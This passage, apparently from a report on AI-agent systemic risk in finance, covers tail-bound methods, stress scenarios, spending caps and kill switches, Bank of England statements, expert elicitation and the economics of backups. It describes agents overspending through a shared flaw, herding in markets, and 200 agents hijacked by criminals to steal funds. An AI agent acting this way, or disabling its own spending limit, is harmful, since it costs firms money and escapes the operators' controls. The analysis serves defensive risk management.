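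To see how much the mix of tasks mattered, Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of easy substances vary from 5 to 35 percent instead of fixing it at 20 percent. The width of the range for the vote grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Treating each substance as one trial had a much larger effect, giving ranges of 4.8 to 40.7 percent for the vote and 0.4 to 33.5 percent for the best model.

This approach is less misleading than a single average score, and an assessor can repeat it whenever the model or the tasks change. But it requires a list of the kinds of task that agents may face, and a systemic crisis may consist largely of situations that nobody has listed.

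### The worst case over all convex tails

An analyst can also learn from events smaller than a crisis by assuming something about the shape of the tail. Extreme-value theory assumes a particular formula for it. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that beyond some threshold the density curve, which shows how common each size is, is convex, meaning it falls less and less steeply as sizes grow. Exponential, lognormal and power-law distributions all have this property far enough into the tail.

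The method has three steps:

1. From data near the threshold, estimate the share of events above it, the height of the density curve at that point and the curve's slope.
2. Consider every convex curve that is compatible with these three numbers.
3. Take the highest probability that any of these curves gives for the event of interest.

Lam and Mottet prove that the search through the infinitely many such curves can be limited to those made of up to three straight segments. The worst case either ends at a finite size or spreads some of the probability ever more thinly towards infinity. To allow for sampling error, they use confidence limits for the three numbers instead of single estimates.

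They tested the method on 100 samples of 200 observations each from a lognormal distribution, and compared it with fitting a generalized Pareto distribution. Only about two observations in a typical sample exceed the threshold of 3.1.

| Size range | True chance | Average worst-case bound | Bound divided by truth | Samples where the bound held | Samples where the generalized Pareto interval held |
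|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.21% | 1.0% | 5 | 94% | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.012% | 0.43% | 36 | 100% | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.00035% | 0.23% | 660 | 100% | 37% |

The generalized Pareto intervals contained the true value less often than the intended 95 percent of the time, so they gave false security. The worst-case bounds were reliable but very wide at large sizes, which follows from the geometry of convex curves. If a convex curve has height h at distance x beyond the threshold, the area under it must be at least 2hx. That area is the share of events above the threshold, β, so h can be at most β/(2x). Doubling the distance therefore only halves the bound, while the true probability falls much faster.

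Lam and Mottet also applied the method to 2,156 Danish fire losses, to price an insurance contract that pays out on losses above 50 million kroner. Only seven losses were that large. Their method gave an upper limit of 1.99 million kroner on the average payout, compared with 0.23 million from the generalized Pareto fit. They recommend the fit for analysts who want only the order of magnitude, and the worst-case method for those who need a limit that holds with high probability.

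For systemic crises, the usual question is how likely a cascade is to exceed some size. The worst-case bound is much less useful for this question. Suppose that 1 percent of cascades exceed the threshold, and that the density there has the height and slope of an exponential distribution. If the density is convex beyond the threshold, at least half of that 1 percent must lie close to the threshold, but the other half can lie arbitrarily far out. The bound is therefore 0.5 percent both for more than 1,000 failures and for more than a million. If the analyst has seen 10,000 independent cascades, none with more than 1,000 failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.03 percent on the chance of exceeding 1,000, without any assumption about the distribution's shape.

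The convexity assumption may also be false, because it rules out a second peak, which threshold models and networks with hubs often produce. Suppose one event in 100 in the test above had fallen in a separate cluster between 9 and 10. A sample of 200 would have had a 13 percent chance of missing the cluster, and the bound of 0.23 percent would then have been less than a quarter of the true probability.

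### Scenarios show how bad a crisis can be at least

A scenario avoids the question of probability. The analyst specifies a shock, such as a faulty update to the most widely used model, and works out the consequences. If the calculation is right, the worst loss among the scenarios shows that a loss of that size is possible. It does not show that larger losses are impossible, because the analyst may have missed a worse scenario:

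worst loss among the scenarios tried ≤ worst possible loss.

The largest loss in any tested scenario is a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Testing more scenarios can raise this bound but cannot make it an upper bound. For example, Kohli's 14 variations of a market model produced only moderate losses, but one simulated market collapsed in a further version.

A bank with enough capital to survive every scenario its supervisor has tried is safer than one without it, but it can still fail in an untested scenario. Deliberately searching for damaging scenarios makes the lower bound more informative because it is more likely than random selection to come close to the worst case.

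### Caps show how bad it can be at most

An upper bound needs something that limits the loss in every scenario, including those that nobody has imagined. For agents that spend money, a simple one is

loss ≤ number of agents × highest spending per agent per hour × hours until they stop.

If 100,000 agents can each spend at most £50 an hour, and an operator can stop all of them within four hours, together they can spend at most £20 million before they are stopped. This limit holds whatever causes the failure and however strongly it spreads. It covers only the money the agents spend, not the effects on anyone who depended on their work.

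Limiting connections between agents can cap the size of a cascade. If agents are in separate groups of 500 with no links between groups, contagion from one agent can reach at most 500. This separation doesn't limit the effects of common shocks, whereas a cap on spending limits the effects of both cascades and common shocks.

A cap is useful only if it is enforced during a crisis. If an agent enforces its own spending limit, the flaw that causes it to overspend may also disable the limit, so it is safer for the bank to enforce it. Lenders may relax borrowing limits when many funds reach them together, and a halt in one market may move the selling to another.

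The chemical test includes a small example of a safeguard that failed under stress. The majority vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors that a single model made. It failed to correct the other one because a server error had removed one of the three models. The system then required the remaining two to agree, so a single omission was enough to produce a wrong answer.

Operators can often measure the reliability of a cap, unlike the probability of a crisis. If an emergency stop works in all of 3,000 trials, the rule of three puts its failure probability below 0.1 percent. The trials should include heavy traffic and partial outages, because 3,000 successes on quiet nights may provide only as much evidence about a crisis as a few independent trials. Operators can also add a second, separate mechanism. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could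 never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Plants that need greater safety must add other mechanisms, which help only if they do not fail for the same reason.

### The Bank of England on agentic AI

In its 2026 statements, the Bank of England relies on scenarios and possible caps and does not estimate the probability of a crisis. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, set out the Bank's position on 1 April in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), to a parliamentary committee that had called for AI-specific stress tests. She wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms used it more.

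The Bank agreed that stress tests and scenarios are valuable, particularly because the future of AI is uncertain. It was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and planning to include AI in its tests of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruptions. It was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when trading agents might herd. These could identify dangerous designs before firms adopt them. Like other scenarios, the simulations would show that certain failures are possible but would not rule out others.

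Breeden went further in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers on 30 June. AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers, so Breeden suggested research into whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden did not yet propose adopting them.

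A market-wide halt would limit how fast prices can fall. It would also give people time to find the fault, which matters because Breeden thinks a person is unlikely to be able to supervise every action an agent takes. It would not limit the total loss, since prices could fall again when trading resumes. If traders expect a halt, some could sell earlier to get out before it begins. A cap on how much agents may borrow or hold would limit their losses more directly, but firms would bear its cost every day, not only in emergencies.

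Breeden also said that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before, and asked whether key firms need completely separate backup systems. That question is hard to answer without a numerical estimate of the probability, which Breeden did not give.

### The case for probabilities

A society that paid for protection against every conceivable crisis would have little money left for anything else. Critics therefore argue that decisions need probabilities, even rough ones. Ashmore makes this case for software. Engineers in Britain often have to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing them further would cost far more than it is worth, and this is difficult without some measure of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini add that people who reject numerical estimates still have to argue that one safety practice makes accidents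 less frequent than another, which is a claim about probability.

Analysts can estimate a probability by questioning experts in a structured way. In the best-known method, which Roger Cooke developed, experts also answer test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. An expert who gives 90 percent ranges for 20 quantities should capture the true value about 18 times. The analyst gives more weight to experts who come close to this hit rate with reasonably narrow ranges. Many individual experts give ranges that are far too narrow. Combinations weighted by performance have usually done better than simple averages.

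That record comes mostly from questions with checkable answers, and the skill may not carry over to estimates that nobody can check, such as a 1 percent chance each year of a crisis among AI agents. Some experts' success in rating nuclear risks is encouraging, but they could inspect the plants and study individual barriers. Experts on agent ecosystems would probably be most useful on similarly narrow questions, such as how often people approve a harmful request.

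Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important, and argue for a formal treatment of how confident experts are in their claims. A simple calculation shows why confidence matters. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that the annual probability of a crisis is at most 0.1 percent. In the worst case, a crisis is certain if the expert is wrong, and the overall probability is

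0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 percent.

Almost all of the total comes from the expert's 1 percent of doubt, so lowering the claimed probability from 0.1 percent to one in a million would reduce the total only to 1.0 percent.

Analysts can also state a range and check whether the decision is the same throughout it. If they do, they should carry the whole range through the calculation. Treating the upper limit as an estimate can distort a decision, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that such an estimate becomes more pessimistic when an analyst combines several limits. Suppose three independent barriers have each passed 30 tests. The rule of three gives each a failure probability of at most 10 percent, and multiplying these limits gives one in 1,000 for all three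 failing. Littlewood and Strigini's average for an observer with no prior knowledge, 1/(n + 2), gives about one in 33,000. A regulator who used the upper limit to compare this system with one whose risk had been estimated from observed failures could easily choose the more dangerous system.

### A cap that needs no crisis probability

Some safeguards are worthwhile whatever the probability of a crisis. A hypothetical platform has 10,000 agents that each pay bills for a small firm, and the firms' accounts hold £50,000 on average. A flaw in the agents' shared model could in principle empty every account, a loss of £500 million. The operator is considering a bank-enforced limit of £1,000 per agent per day, with larger payments needing the owner's approval.

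Last year, criminals took control of 200 agents and stole an average of £5,000 through each, or £1 million in total. If owners notice a theft within a day, the limit would reduce this to at most £200,000. Approving larger payments would cost owners about £300,000 a year in time. The limit would therefore save at least £500,000 a year even if there were never a crisis. It would also reduce the most the agents could lose in one day without approval from £500 million to £10 million.

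The operator can justify this limit with the record of ordinary thefts, since 200 a year is enough to estimate their cost fairly well. A higher crisis probability only strengthens the case. That might not hold if the limit itself could cause a crisis, for instance by delaying wages and rent at thousands of firms on the same day. The operator could reduce that risk by letting owners approve regular payments in advance.

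### A backup that depends on the probability

Separate backup systems are different because they bring little benefit until a crisis occurs. Suppose a crisis among payment agents would cost a country £20 billion. A basic backup, which lets people make essential payments by hand, costs £10 million a year and would prevent £4 billion of the loss. A full backup, with separate software and models, costs £100 million a year and would prevent £10 billion. The table shows the expected net benefit in millions of pounds a year.

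| Annual probability of a crisis | No backup | Basic backup | Full backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −6 | −90 |
| 1% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 5% | 0 | 190 | 400 |

Having no backup is best if the probability is below 0.25 percent, the basic backup is best between 0.25 and 1.5 percent, and the full backup is best above 1.5 percent. If experts agree only that the probability is between 0.1 and 5 percent, any of the three options could be best.

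A government could choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option's net benefit falls short of the best option's at the true probability. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent, the maximum regret is £400 million for no backup, £210 million for the basic backup and £90 million for the full one, so the government would choose the full backup. If the range ended at 2 percent, the figures would be £100 million, £30 million and £90 million respectively, and it would choose the basic one.

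This rule avoids having to choose a single probability, but the decision still depends on whether the range should end at 2 or 5 percent. It would take 150 years without a crisis to rule out rates above 2 percent a year from the record alone. The government might do better to look for a cheaper form of full backup. If full backup cost £20 million a year instead of £100 million, it would be the best choice over either range, with a maximum regret of at most £10 million.
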